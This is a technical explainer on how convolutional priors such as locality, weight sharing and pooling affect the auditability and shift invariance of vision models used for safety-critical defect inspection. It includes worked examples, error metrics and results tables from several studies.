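# Interpretable and invariant features in vision models for safety-critical inspection

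## What does an inspection model compute, and what would an auditor check?

Non-destructive testing examines a part for flaws without damaging it. Inspectors take X-ray, ultrasound or ordinary camera images of turbine blades, welds, castings and pressure vessels, look for cracks, pores and foreign inclusions, and decide whether the part may go into service. Vision models, which learn from example images to tell flawed material from sound, now examine some of these images. Many of these models are convolutional neural networks. Each unit in such a network receives input only from a small neighbourhood, the same filter applies at every position, and later stages reduce the responses in a region to one number. These constraints, called architectural priors, are built in before training and limit the functions that the network can learn.

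These priors let a network learn from fewer images and with less computation. In safety-critical inspection, where someone is accountable for the verdict, they might also make the network's features easier to audit by restricting where each feature's evidence can come from and how the feature can vary. A feature here is a quantity that the network computes from an image and uses in its decision. Whether these restrictions make auditing easier, and how much they reduce accuracy, depends first on what the network computes and what the auditor wants to find out.

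### One inspection, three possible tasks

Engine makers are interested in silicon carbide ceramic composites (SiC/SiC) for the hot parts of aircraft engines. An X-ray tomograph images such a part from many angles and computes a stack of slices through it, in which dense material is bright and air is dark. Inspectors check the slices by eye, which is slow, and two inspectors may disagree about the same slice. In *Interpretable Computer Vision for Defect Detection in X-ray Tomography*, Peña Corredor, Lesseur and colleagues (2026) trained networks to help inspectors. They used four laboratory specimens that resembled aerospace parts but deliberately contained far more flaws. Some flaws were pores, which stand out clearly, and others were long, faint and line-like, with blurry boundaries.

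An engineer could use a model for any of three tasks. In patch classification, the model labels a small square of the slice "flaw" or "no flaw". In segmentation, it marks every pixel that belongs to a flaw, producing an outline. In anomaly detection, it learns from flawless parts only and flags whatever deviates from them. This suits a factory that has very few flawed examples, but an alarm then indicates only that a part differs from the training parts, and a harmless change in texture can trigger it.

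Peña Corredor and colleagues considered segmentation but dropped it because their experts agreed poorly on where a line-like flaw begins and ends, so the outlines gave no stable target to learn from. Drawing outlines also took much longer than labelling squares. The team instead used patches of 64 by 64 pixels, cut from slices of 930 by 1,485. Of 51,429 patches, 12,410 were so dark that the team labelled them sound automatically, and annotators inspected the other 39,019 one by one. About 2.7% of all patches contained a flaw. The team then discarded most of the sound patches, leaving 1,400 flawed and 2,784 sound patches for training and testing.

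### Counting misses and false alarms

A missed flaw can go into service inside an engine and grow until the part fails. A false alarm means an expert has to check the part again and, at worst, a sound part is scrapped. Because these errors have such different consequences, one overall score can't describe an inspection model. Evaluation usually starts with four counts: flaws detected, flaws missed, false alarms, and sound parts correctly passed.

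The team's main network was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with about fifty layers. Of the 152 flawed patches in the test set, it flagged 147 and missed 5. Of the 266 sound patches, it passed 254 and wrongly flagged 12. The common error measures can be calculated from these counts, except ROC-AUC, which requires the network's score for each patch. The last column of the table shows results for a second network from the same study, which classifies a patch by comparing it with learned reference points.

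| Measure | What it is | ResNet-50 | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (also called recall) | flawed patches flagged ÷ all flawed patches | 147/152 = 0.967 | 139/152 = 0.914 |
| Specificity | sound patches passed ÷ all sound patches | 254/266 = 0.955 | 261/266 = 0.981 |
| Precision | flawed patches flagged ÷ all patches flagged | 147/159 = 0.925 | 139/144 = 0.965 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity) | 0.945 | 0.939 |
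| ROC-AUC | chance that a random flawed patch scores higher than a random sound one | 0.993 | 0.994 |

The network outputs a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns that score into a verdict. Lowering the threshold catches more flaws but raises more false alarms. For every threshold, the ROC curve plots sensitivity against the share of sound patches wrongly flagged. ROC-AUC is the area under that curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

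The two networks have nearly the same F1 and ROC-AUC, but the second missed 13 flaws and the first missed 5. The team points out that the confidence intervals overlap at this sample size, so the true gap may be smaller. F1 hides the difference because it gives misses and false alarms equal weight. It is twice the number of flaws caught, divided by that doubled number plus the misses and the false alarms. ROC-AUC hides the difference because it covers every threshold, including many that no inspector would use.

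The threshold should depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is c times as bad, flagging every patch whose probability of a flaw exceeds 1/(1 + c) minimises the expected harm. If c is 100, the threshold is about 1%. Peña Corredor and colleagues instead chose the threshold that maximised F1, which was 0.361 for the ResNet-50. If the score is read as a probability, that threshold suits a case where a miss is less than twice as bad as a false alarm. Maximising F1 is normal for a research comparison, but an engine maker would have to set the threshold again.

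The mix of flawed and sound patches matters as much as the threshold. At the original rate of 2.7%, 270 of every 10,000 patches would contain a flaw. At the test-set error rates, the ResNet-50 would catch about 261 of them, miss 9, and raise about 440 false alarms among the sound patches. Precision would fall from 0.925 to roughly 0.37. This projection is rough because the team discarded sound patches by brightness rather than at random. Production parts should contain fewer flaws than these specimens did, which would lower precision further. Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is misleading at such rates. A program that passed every patch would be 97.3% accurate on the original mix, while the ResNet-50 was 95.9% accurate on its test set.

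Because there were only 152 flawed patches, the 95% interval for the ResNet-50's sensitivity is wide, from 0.936 to 0.993. The network may miss fewer than 1% of flawed patches or more than 6%. The miss rate for parts can also differ from the miss rate for patches. If the network misses one patch of a long crack, it can still detect the crack from neighboring patches, but if a pore lies within a single patch, missing that patch means missing the pore.

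### From pixels to a feature map

The basic operation of these networks is simple enough to do by hand. A convolutional layer has a filter, a small grid of numbers, say 3 by 3. Lay the filter over a pixel and its eight neighbours, multiply each of the nine grey values by the filter number on top of it, add up the products, add a constant, and write the result at that position in a new grid. Then move one pixel along and repeat. The textbook chapter *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* gives the formula as follows, in slightly different notation:

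H(i, j) = u + Σ K(a, b) · X(i + a, j + b)

X is the input image, K the filter and u the constant. The sum runs over the offsets a and b, each from −1 to 1 for a 3 by 3 filter. H is the feature map, which holds one feature's value at every position.

Suppose each row of the filter is 1, −2, 1 and u is zero. Sound matrix in the engine-part slices has a grey value of around 110 out of 255. Over uniform matrix, each row gives 110 − 220 + 110 = 0, so the response is 0. Now suppose the image contains a vertical crack one pixel wide, with a grey value of 60. When the filter is centred on the crack, each row gives 110 − 120 + 110 = 100, and the response is 300. One pixel to either side, each row gives −50 and the response is −150. Most networks then apply a function that replaces negative values with zero, leaving a map that is zero everywhere except along the crack.

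In a real network, training sets these nine numbers, along with those of many other filters that run in parallel. Each filter in the next layer takes all the resulting maps as input.

A fully connected layer that turns a 64 by 64 patch into a map of the same size has a separate weight for every pair of its 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which makes 16,777,216 weights. The 3 by 3 filter has nine, plus the constant. Two separate priors account for this reduction. Local connectivity alone, with nine inputs per output but a different filter at each position, would leave 36,864 weights (slightly fewer, given the edges). Weight sharing alone, with one filter for all positions but a filter large enough to span the whole patch, would leave 127 × 127 = 16,129. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ankile, Heggland and Krange, 2020) describes locally connected layers, which have local connectivity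 without weight sharing. Such layers suit images in which different places hold different things, such as centred photographs of faces with the eyes near the top.

One can think of a convolutional layer as a fully connected layer in which nearly all the weights are fixed at zero and the rest must be the same at every position. Ankile and colleagues, following the standard textbook treatment, call this an infinitely strong prior because no amount of training data can change it. Peña Corredor and colleagues instead handled rotation through training. They flipped patches at random and turned some by up to 15 degrees, which encourages the network to treat a turned crack like an upright one but does not guarantee it. An auditor can confirm a built-in constraint by reading the network's specification, but has to check a learned behavior by testing, which can cover only some of the cases.

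A fully connected network could in principle learn the same nine numbers everywhere, but in practice it tends not to. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) showed that fully connected networks can do badly at learning to ignore small smooth deformations of an image. Convolutional networks are much better suited to this, and the networks that ignored such deformations more tended to be more accurate. Accuracy alone is therefore a reason to use the convolutional priors, even if they don't help the auditor.

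### How far the evidence reaches

A unit in the first layer depends on a 3 by 3 square of pixels. A unit in the second layer depends on nine first-layer units with overlapping neighbourhoods, which together cover a 5 by 5 square of the image. The region of the input that can affect a unit is its receptive field. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that nothing outside that region affects the unit's value. An auditor can rely on this about as firmly as on any statement about a neural network.

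Three layers of 3 by 3 filters give a field of 7 by 7, the example in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021). For the general case Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out a rule that runs backwards from a single unit at the end of the network, where the width r is 1. At each layer, with filter width k and stride s (the number of pixels the filter moves between applications), the width one layer earlier is

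s · r + (k − s)

With three 3 by 3 layers at stride 1, the width goes from 1 to 3 to 5 to 7. If the middle layer has a stride of 2, it goes from 1 to 3 to 7 to 9. Strides multiply, so the field grows very fast after a few of them. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025) examines an image-reconstruction network whose field is 49 pixels wide at depth 1, 143 at depth 2, 331 at depth 3 and more than 640 at depth 4, which covers the whole image.

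The code library that accompanies the article by Araujo, Norris and Sim, *receptive field*, lists a ResNet-50 with a receptive field of 483 pixels and an overall stride of 32. With that stride, a 64 by 64 engine-part patch produces final feature maps of 2 by 2. Each of those four positions can depend on every pixel of the patch, so the locality built into the first layers is lost. The evidence in that study is limited instead by the patch boundaries, because the team cut the slice into squares and nothing outside a square can affect how the network classifies it. Annotators could view the surroundings of a patch when they were unsure, so some labels may rest on context that the network never receives.

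Pixels within a unit's receptive field don't all influence its output equally. Luo and colleagues measured a pixel's influence by the derivative of the unit's output with respect to that pixel, which is how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. A central pixel is connected to the output by more paths through the layers than a pixel at the edge. With three layers of width 3 in one dimension, the numbers of paths for the seven pixels are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. As layers are added, this profile approaches a bell curve whose width grows only with the square root of the number of layers. The full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the part with real influence, which Luo and colleagues call the effective receptive field, becomes a smaller fraction of it. In their experiments with artificial networks, the fitted exponent was 0.56, fairly close to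 the theoretical 0.5.

The effective receptive field is an average over many inputs, so an auditor can't assume that the evidence for a particular decision came from that small central region. The full receptive field is a limit that holds for every image, including the occasional one in which something near the edge changes the decision.

### Pooling, and how these networks came to inspection

Pooling follows some of the filters. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) describes it as sliding a window over the feature map and summarising the values in the window with a function. Maximum pooling keeps the largest value in the window, and average pooling keeps the mean. Global average pooling takes the mean over the whole feature map, so each feature becomes one number for the entire image.

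The choice of pooling affects how small flaws register. If the crack in the example above is 16 pixels long in a 64 by 64 patch, the responses along it add up to 4,800. Maximum pooling over the whole map gives 300, the same as for a crack of any other length above two pixels. Global average pooling gives 4,800/4,096, or about 1.2, and halving the crack's length halves that number. Maximum pooling is therefore sensitive to a tiny flaw but also to a single noisy spot, while average pooling reflects the extent of the flaw but can make a small one hard to detect. ResNet-50 uses global average pooling at the end, but by then its features are no longer simple line detectors, so this arithmetic applies only loosely.

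*Steel Defect Classification with Max-Pooling Convolutional Neural Networks* (Masci et al., 2012), an early landmark in inspection, reported an error rate of 7% on seven types of steel defect, no more than half the rate of classifiers that used hand-designed features. The task was modest by present standards, but the trade-off between accuracy and explainable features still matters. An engineer who designs a feature, such as a count of edges in each direction, can tell an auditor what it measures. Masci and colleagues gave the network raw pixels and let training find the features, so nobody had specified what any of them stood for.

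Some newer vision models have weaker priors. A vision transformer cuts the image into tiles, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each tile into a list of numbers together with a code for its position. In every layer, each tile's numbers become a weighted mixture of information from all tiles, and the network computes the mixing weights afresh for each image from the tiles' contents. The network keeps a form of weight sharing, since it applies the same learned matrices to every tile, but it has no built-in locality. Any tile can draw on any other from the first layer on, so the receptive field is the whole image. If the network relies on small neighbourhoods, that is because of its training data, not its structure.

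### Equivariance and invariance

Weight sharing has a mathematical consequence that people often cite as a reason to trust these networks. Let x be an image and T a shift, for instance three pixels to the right. A function f is equivariant to the shift if

f(Tx) = Tf(x)

which means that shifting the image and then computing gives the same result as computing first and then shifting the result. A function is invariant to the shift if

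f(Tx) = f(x)

so that the shift makes no difference at all.

A convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts because K and u are the same at every position. If the image shifts by v rows and w columns, its value at (i, j) becomes X(i − v, j − w). The layer then outputs u + Σ K(a, b) · X(i − v + a, j − w + b) at (i, j), which is the old output at (i − v, j − w). A crack's trace in the feature map therefore moves by the same amount as the crack. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* also proves the converse, that a layer that computes weighted sums and is equivariant to every shift must share its weights across positions. Replacing negative values with zero preserves equivariance because it happens at each position separately, and a stack of equivariant layers is also equivariant.

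Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean. If the maps are equivariant to shifts, shifting the input only rearranges their values, which leaves the mean unchanged, so the output is invariant. The same holds for a global maximum.

This argument assumes that every layer works at full resolution. A layer with a stride of 2 skips every other position, so the equality holds exactly only for shifts by an even number of pixels. How much this affects real networks has to be measured. The argument also assumes an image without borders. In a real image, a shift pushes content out on one side, and the network usually pads the edges with zeros. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) shows that convolutional networks can use these border effects to detect absolute position, even far from the border, because their receptive fields are so large. Small patches are an extreme case,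 because a final unit in a ResNet-50 has a receptive field 483 pixels wide, and on a 64-pixel patch most of that field is padding.

Shifts are also the only transformation the proof covers. The standard textbook chapter *Convolutional Networks* notes that convolution is not naturally equivariant to rotation or changes of scale. If the crack in the earlier example is turned by 90 degrees, so that it runs horizontally, each row of the line filter gives zero. The total response is then zero, and the network has to learn another filter for horizontal cracks.

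Invariance also discards information. A network that pools over the whole image can detect a pore but not locate it. Inspectors care about location, and Peña Corredor and colleagues mention critical regions of a part and acceptance limits for each zone. Their system keeps the location because it runs the same network on every patch and arranges the results in a grid. The grid is coarsely equivariant, since shifting the slice by 64 pixels shifts the results by one square. Only the result within each square is meant to be invariant.

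### What an auditor might want from a feature

A feature may be called "auditable" because an auditor can tell where in the image its evidence lies, can name what it responds to (such as a pore or the edge of the part), or can predict when it will fail. A design may allow any of these without the others.

The priors help most with locating the evidence. A response with a 7-by-7 receptive field can depend only on those 49 pixels, but a receptive field 483 pixels wide covers the whole of a 64-pixel patch and so can't narrow down the location within it. Weight sharing makes responses comparable across positions. A response of 300 in one corner comes from the same calculation as a response of 300 in the middle, so the map can show accurately where the feature is strong. Pooling removes the location from the final number, but it can be recovered, because a maximum comes from a particular position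 and a mean can be split into the contributions from each position. A network with small receptive fields, one set of filters and a simple final pooling step could therefore, in principle, show exactly which regions produced its decision.

Naming the feature a filter detects is harder. Local connectivity narrows the candidates, because a 3 by 3 filter can detect only a limited number of patterns. Weight sharing leaves the auditor one filter to interpret instead of 4,096, and lets the auditor compare its strongest responses from all over the part to find what they have in common. Pooling adds little beyond making exact position irrelevant to the name. These priors limit where the evidence comes from, but they don't settle what the feature means or guarantee that it can be named. The line filter responds to a crack, for example, but it would respond just as strongly to a scratch, a thin gap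 that is part of the design, or a streak left by the scanner if the grey values matched.

In the engine-part study, Peña Corredor and colleagues examined the 2,048 numbers that their plain ResNet-50 computes for each patch and found that the patches fell into two groups. One held uniform patches, whether all material or all air. The other held patches with strong contrast, where pores, line-like flaws and the healthy outer edges of the part were almost completely mixed. The team pictured these groups with UMAP, a method that flattens many dimensions into two and can distort distances, but it met the same problem when it worked with the full set of numbers. Although the network had every prior described here and a sensitivity of 0.967, its features were organised mainly around contrast and only secondarily around flaws. An auditor who knew only where the evidence lay would have found the right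 square but might well have misidentified the feature the network was using there.

An auditor can predict some failures from the network's architectural priors before running any tests. A network can't use evidence from outside its receptive field, so it will miss a flaw that shows only by comparison with distant material. Because the network applies the same weights at every position, a filter that misses a flaw in one place will miss it everywhere else, apart from the effects of borders and strides. The failure therefore affects the whole part, but the auditor has fewer cases to test. Pooling can also make the network confuse different arrangements of flaws. When the features are local and the last step is a global mean, ten pores in a row give nearly the same output as the same ten pores scattered, although the row may be the start of a crack.

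These failures are structural. Others come from the data, for example when images come from a new scanner, show a new weave of fibres or contain a kind of flaw missing from the training set. Certifying bodies care a great deal about these, because they want to know the conditions under which a model remains valid. So far, testing is the only guide to them. In tests of their second network, Peña Corredor and colleagues found no errors among patches that the network matched to pure air, or among those it matched to pores and lines together. All the errors were among patches it matched to plain material, material with an edge, pores alone or lines alone, and most were where these groups meet.

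## Does the answer stay the same when the part moves in the image?

A part rarely appears in exactly the same place in two images, because the fixture has some play, the camera vibrates, or the software cuts the image into patches on a slightly different grid. These shifts shouldn't affect the verdict if the flaw is the same. The proof of shift equivariance doesn't guarantee this for real inspection networks, because they use strides and work on images with borders.

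### Why pooling depends on position

*Investigating Shift Equivalence of Convolutional Neural Networks in Industrial Defect Segmentation* (Qu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. Maximum pooling with a window of two and a stride of two divides the row 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 into the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and (3, 2), and outputs [2, 4, 3]. If the row shifts one step to the left, so that the 1 drops out and a 5 enters on the right, the pairs become (2, 3), (4, 3) and (2, 5). The output is then [3, 4, 5], which is not a shifted copy of [2, 4, 3].

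In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) split maximum pooling into two steps to find where equivariance fails. The first step takes the maximum of every neighbouring pair, so the full row 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 5 becomes 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 5. This step is equivariant because it treats every pair alike. Only the second step, which keeps every other value, breaks equivariance. It gives 2, 4, 3 if it starts from the first value and 3, 4, 5 if it starts from the second.

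The distortion is aliasing, which occurs when a signal is sampled too coarsely to capture its fine detail. A layer that keeps every second value can capture a pattern that takes more than four positions to repeat. It turns a finer pattern into a coarser one that was never in the image, much as a wheel in a film can seem to turn backwards because the frames are too far apart. The false pattern depends on which positions the layer keeps.

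The earlier line filter gave 300 on a crack one pixel wide and −150 on either side of it. A layer with a stride of 2 computes only every other column. If the crack lies on one of those columns, the feature map contains a line of 300. If the crack lies one pixel to the side, the map contains only the two columns of −150, which the network replaces with zeros, so the crack vanishes from that map. Some of a trained network's other filters would probably still respond, but the later layers receive different numbers for the same crack.

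Each further stride of 2 makes the mismatch worse. Zhang compared shifted feature maps layer by layer in a network with five pooling layers. The maps matched perfectly up to the first subsampling step, then only for shifts by multiples of 2 pixels, then only for multiples of 4, and so on. A ResNet-50 has an overall stride of 32, so even without border effects, its final maps are guaranteed to match only if the vertical and horizontal shifts are both multiples of 32 pixels. This is true of one in 1,024 whole-pixel shifts.

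Global average pooling at the end of the network can't fix this, because it averages values that have already changed. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues replaced the large fully connected layers at the end of VGG-16, an older network, with global average pooling. This cut the average relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05 and the number of parameters from about 138 million to about 14 million. The remaining sensitivity rose and fell at regular intervals as the shift grew, and the team traced it to the pooling layers.

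Real parts also move by fractions of a pixel, and these shifts can cause errors in steps that handle whole-pixel shifts correctly. Replacing negative values with zero puts sharp corners into a smooth signal, and a corner contains finer detail than the pixel grid can hold. Normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network to keep training stable, can have a similar effect. Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2025), in *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that batch normalisation, the kind used in ResNet, is equivariant to fractional shifts. The kind used in ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, is equivariant only to whole-pixel shifts, because it divides the values at each position by a different number. Its error on real feature maps was small, a distance of about 0.002, compared with about 0.000001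 for batch normalisation.

### New pixels at the border

Zero padding can produce a false flaw signal at the edge of an image. Suppose a filter finds bright lines, such as dense inclusions, and each of its three rows is −1, 2, −1. Over a uniform matrix with a grey value of 110, it gives 0. At the left edge, the neighbour outside the image is zero, so each row gives 0 + 220 − 110 = 110 and the total response is 330. A real bright line 50 grey levels above the matrix would give a weaker response of 300.

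Later layers can learn to ignore this false line because it always appears in the same place. But the network then treats a response differently depending on where it occurs, so it could also discount a real inclusion beside the edge. This is one way padding lets a network detect absolute position, an effect that *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* demonstrated.

Padding with something other than zeros doesn't remove the problem, because the content at the border changes whenever the camera moves. Qu and colleagues passed two windows, one pixel apart, through the first subsampling stage of a network they had designed to resist shifts. They then aligned the two feature maps and subtracted one from the other. The maps were identical in the middle but differed markedly at the borders, and later layers spread such differences inwards as the receptive fields grow.

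### One flaw, three sizes

The practical effect is clearest when a network measures a flaw. Qu and colleagues cropped a window around a 44-pixel flaw on a steel surface, and a segmentation network measured the flaw as 49 pixels. The measurement rose to 55 pixels when they moved the window up one pixel, and to 63 when they moved it down one pixel from the starting position. If the acceptance limit were 60 pixels, the same flaw would pass in the first two positions and fail in the third.

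The main tests used a public set of 35 photographs of silicon steel strip, each 640 by 480 pixels. Twenty show spot defects and fifteen show pits. About 80% of the photographs were used for training and 10% each for validation and testing, all cut into windows of 128 by 128 pixels. For testing, the window moved across each photograph one pixel at a time, so some windows had the flaw well inside and others had it within 40 pixels of the border. The many overlapping test windows come from only three or four photographs.

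They measured the variance of two quantities across all the windows from one photograph. The first is the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted and true outlines, which is the number of pixels inside both outlines divided by the number inside either. The second is the flaw's predicted area. The area measure doesn't require a true outline, so a factory could calculate it on its own unlabelled images.

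The starting point was a U-Net, a widely used segmentation network that shrinks the image through several pooling layers and then enlarges it again. Its predicted flaw area varied between windows that differed only in where they were cut. For flaws in the middle of the window, the variance averaged 103, a typical spread of about 10 pixels. Near the border, the spread was between 11 and 12 pixels.

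### Choosing the grid by its content

An earlier remedy, adaptive polyphase sampling, still keeps every second value but chooses the starting point based on the content. The row 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 contains two interleaved grids, [1, 3, 3] and [2, 4, 2]. The method squares the values in each grid, adds them up, and keeps the grid with the larger sum. The sums are 19 and 24, so it keeps [2, 4, 2]. If the row shifts by one step and the value that falls off one end returns at the other, no values are lost and the row becomes 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1. The two grids are the same apart from their order and starting point, so the method again keeps [2, 4, 2].

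In a real shift, a new value enters from outside the image. If that value is 5, the row becomes 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 5, and its grids are [2, 4, 2] and [3, 3, 5], with sums of squares of 24 and 43. The method now keeps the other grid, so one new value at the border has changed the whole output. In a large feature map, the border contributes a much smaller share of each sum than in a row of six, so the choice flips less often, but it can still flip.

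Qu and colleagues therefore ignored the border when choosing a grid. Their layer splits each feature map into four interleaved grids (two starting rows times two starting columns). A small network scores each grid after trimming an eighth of it from every side. The layer adds the four grids with weights that strongly favour the best one, and a matching layer later returns the values to their original positions. For the row of six, they report [1.9, 3.9, 2.0] before the real shift and [2.0, 3.9, 2.1] after it. They proved that the pair of layers is exactly equivariant if one ignores the borders and gives the best grid all the weight.

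They repeated the test on four more sets of images: screws, leather and hazelnuts from a standard anomaly detection collection, and photovoltaic modules from a maintenance collection. The spread in the table is the square root of their average variance.

| Images | Mean overlap, U-Net | Mean overlap, modified | Spread of area, U-Net | Spread of area, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, flaw in the middle | 69.8% | 78.2% | 10.2 pixels | 1.6 pixels |
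| Steel, flaw near the border | 68.7% | 75.9% | 11.5 pixels | 1.9 pixels |
| Screws | 74.4% | 81.8% | 8.4 pixels | 4.0 pixels |
| Leather | 76.0% | 81.7% | 25.8 pixels | 6.8 pixels |
| Hazelnuts | 80.5% | 82.5% | 11.3 pixels | 3.6 pixels |
| Photovoltaic modules | 95.8% | 97.3% | 8.6 pixels | 6.5 pixels |

The modified network was steadier than the plain U-Net on every set, and also more accurate. On steel, its sensitivity rose from 83.1% to 93.0% for flaws in the middle and from 82.2% to 87.4% near the border. The gain varies a good deal, though, and most of the spread remained on the photovoltaic modules. Much as the row of six suggests, adaptive polyphase sampling had a spread on steel of about 3 pixels in the middle but about 6 near the border.

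The team removed one component at a time to see which ones mattered. Without the trimming, the spread for flaws in the middle rose from 1.6 to 3.9 pixels and the overlap fell from 78.2% to 71.6%. Removing the blurring filter cut the spread in the middle almost to zero, but it also lowered the overlap to 72.3%, losing much of the gain. An engineer would therefore have to choose between the steadiest version and the one that draws the best outlines.

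Processing a 128 by 128 pixel window took 9.2 milliseconds instead of 3.7, and a 512 by 512 window took 38.9 instead of 22.7. The team puts the limit for industrial use at 40 milliseconds, so the larger window was only 1.1 milliseconds under it on the graphics card they used.

### Larger networks and more varied training

A large network trained on many images may not learn to ignore small shifts unless it is designed to. Qu and colleagues tested a network built on the Segment Anything Model, a large pretrained segmentation model. It drew slightly better outlines than their modified U-Net, with a mean overlap of 79.4% for flaws in the middle, but the spread in its predicted areas was about 4 pixels, more than twice the U-Net's.

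Shifman and Weiss (2024) ran a broader test in *Lost in Translation*, using everyday photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. They resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and gave the network a 224 by 224 crop. Moving the crop one pixel sideways removes a column of pixels from one side and adds a new one on the other, much as a slight turn of the camera would. They chose 1,000 photographs in which the main object stays in view in every crop.

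Researchers have defined two measures of whether a network's output stays the same when the image shifts. Consistency is the probability that a random shift from an allowed set leaves the output unchanged. Adversarial robustness is the share of images for which no shift in the set changes the output, so even a deliberate search for a bad position would fail. Adversarial robustness can never be higher than consistency.

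They applied both measures to the predicted category and to the features, which are the network's internal list of numbers for a picture. For the features, they used these numbers to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same category, then checked whether a shift changed which picture was most similar. The table shows their results for shifts of one pixel. DINOv2 is a large vision transformer trained without labels, and the alias-free network is a modified ConvNeXt designed to be insensitive to shifts.

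| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, category | Adversarial robustness, category | Consistency, nearest picture | Adversarial robustness, nearest picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 94.5% | 86.5% | 76.0% | 46.3% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.8% | 62.4% |
| Alias-free network | 74.9% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 89.8% |

In 13.5% of the photographs, some one-pixel shift changed the category that a ResNet-50 predicted. DINOv2 did better but was far from invariant, and its output also oscillated as the crop moved. Shifman and Weiss attribute the oscillation to DINOv2 cutting images into separate tiles, which has much the same effect as a large stride. The alias-free network was the steadiest of the three but the least accurate.

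The nearest-picture figures somewhat exaggerate how much the features change. Among 1,300 similar pictures, the two best matches may be almost tied, so a tiny change in the features can swap them. The measure is still relevant to auditing because some inspection models justify a verdict by showing the most similar stored example. If a shift changes that example but not the verdict, testing only the verdicts won't reveal that the justification is unstable.

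These results are from 2024, and both ordinary networks are older. But the results show that very large-scale training had not removed the problem by then.

Training can still greatly reduce a network's sensitivity to shifts. Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) mattered more for shift invariance than the architecture did. But in the steel results, the U-Net's measurements still varied by about 10 pixels, even though it trained on windows cut at random positions, which showed flaws in many different places. Qu and colleagues also tried augmenting the training images for their modified network with rotations, flips, changes of brightness and contrast, and blanked-out blocks. The overlap barely changed and the spread grew slightly. Since none of these alterations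 was a shift, that result is only weak evidence about augmentation with shifts.

Learned invariance also weakens on images unlike the training set. In *Alias-Free Convnets*, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) shifted ImageNet photographs degraded by noise, blur and similar damage. In networks that had only learned to tolerate shifts, the relative loss of accuracy due to shifting grew with the damage, from 5% to as much as 23%. An inspection model may face a similar change in its images when a factory replaces its scanner, and a shift test on the old scanner's images wouldn't reveal any resulting loss of invariance.

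### Blurring and the hairline crack

The standard fix for aliasing is to blur a signal before subsampling it, which removes detail that the coarser grid can't represent. Zhang inserted a small blurring filter between the maximum and subsampling steps of max pooling, and before subsampling in other layers with a stride. In his example, the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 pools to [0, 1, 0, 1], but after a shift of one position it pools to [1, 1, 1, 1]. With blurring, the results are [0.5, 1, 0.5, 1] and [0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75], which are much closer to each other.

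In a ResNet-50, this blurring raised consistency on ImageNet by 0.8 to 2.1 points, and stronger blurring helped more. Doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although Zhang had expected that too much blurring might destroy useful information. However, recognizing everyday photographs rarely depends on a line one pixel wide, so the accuracy gain may not carry over to inspection tasks that do depend on such fine detail.

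The crack has a grey value of 60 in a matrix of 110, a contrast of 50. The common blurring filter [1, 2, 1]/4 replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. Applied across the crack, it gives the crack pixel a value of 27.5 + 30 + 27.5 = 85, which halves the contrast to 25. The other half spreads to the neighbouring columns, where the value drops to 97.5, a contrast of 12.5 on each side. Blurring along the crack changes nothing, because the crack is uniform in that direction.

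Blurring makes the network more stable. If the network keeps every second column without blurring, it either gets the crack at its full contrast of 50 or misses it completely, depending on the crack's position. With blurring, it gets either one column with a contrast of 25 or two columns with 12.5 each. The crack survives in both cases with the same total contrast, but the signal is fainter.

Whether a fainter crack is harder to find depends on the noise. If the noise in each pixel is independent, blurring in both directions reduces it to 37.5% of its former strength, while the contrast of a long straight crack falls only to 50%, so the crack stands out more than before. A pore one pixel across stands out less, because its contrast falls to 25%. Noise in a tomographic scan is usually correlated between neighbouring pixels, so blurring removes less of it, and both flaws stand out less than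 they would with independent noise. Blurring can also merge two hairline cracks separated by a single pixel of sound material into one even band of contrast 25.

The effect of blurring depends on where it is applied. In maximum pooling, Zhang's design takes the dense maximum first, which widens a one-pixel response to two pixels, so blurring leaves 75% of the peak. A layer with a stride doesn't widen the response, so only 50% remains. ConvNeXt is harder to blur well because it has no non-linear step before it first reduces the resolution, so blurring there is equivalent to blurring the photograph itself. Michaeli and colleagues blurred at that point and also changed the non-linear steps, and accuracy fell 3.12 points below that of the original network. Adding a non-linear step before the blur brought accuracy back to within 0.61 points of the original.

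On the steel strip, blurring alone raised the mean overlap for flaws in the middle from 69.8% with the plain U-Net to 73.2% and halved the spread of the area to about 5 pixels. But it also lowered sensitivity from 83.1% to 80.2%, which is a poor trade in an inspection where missing a flaw is the more serious error. Blurring doesn't have to reduce sensitivity, since the blurring filter in the modified network of Qu and colleagues left it almost unchanged.

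### Networks without aliasing

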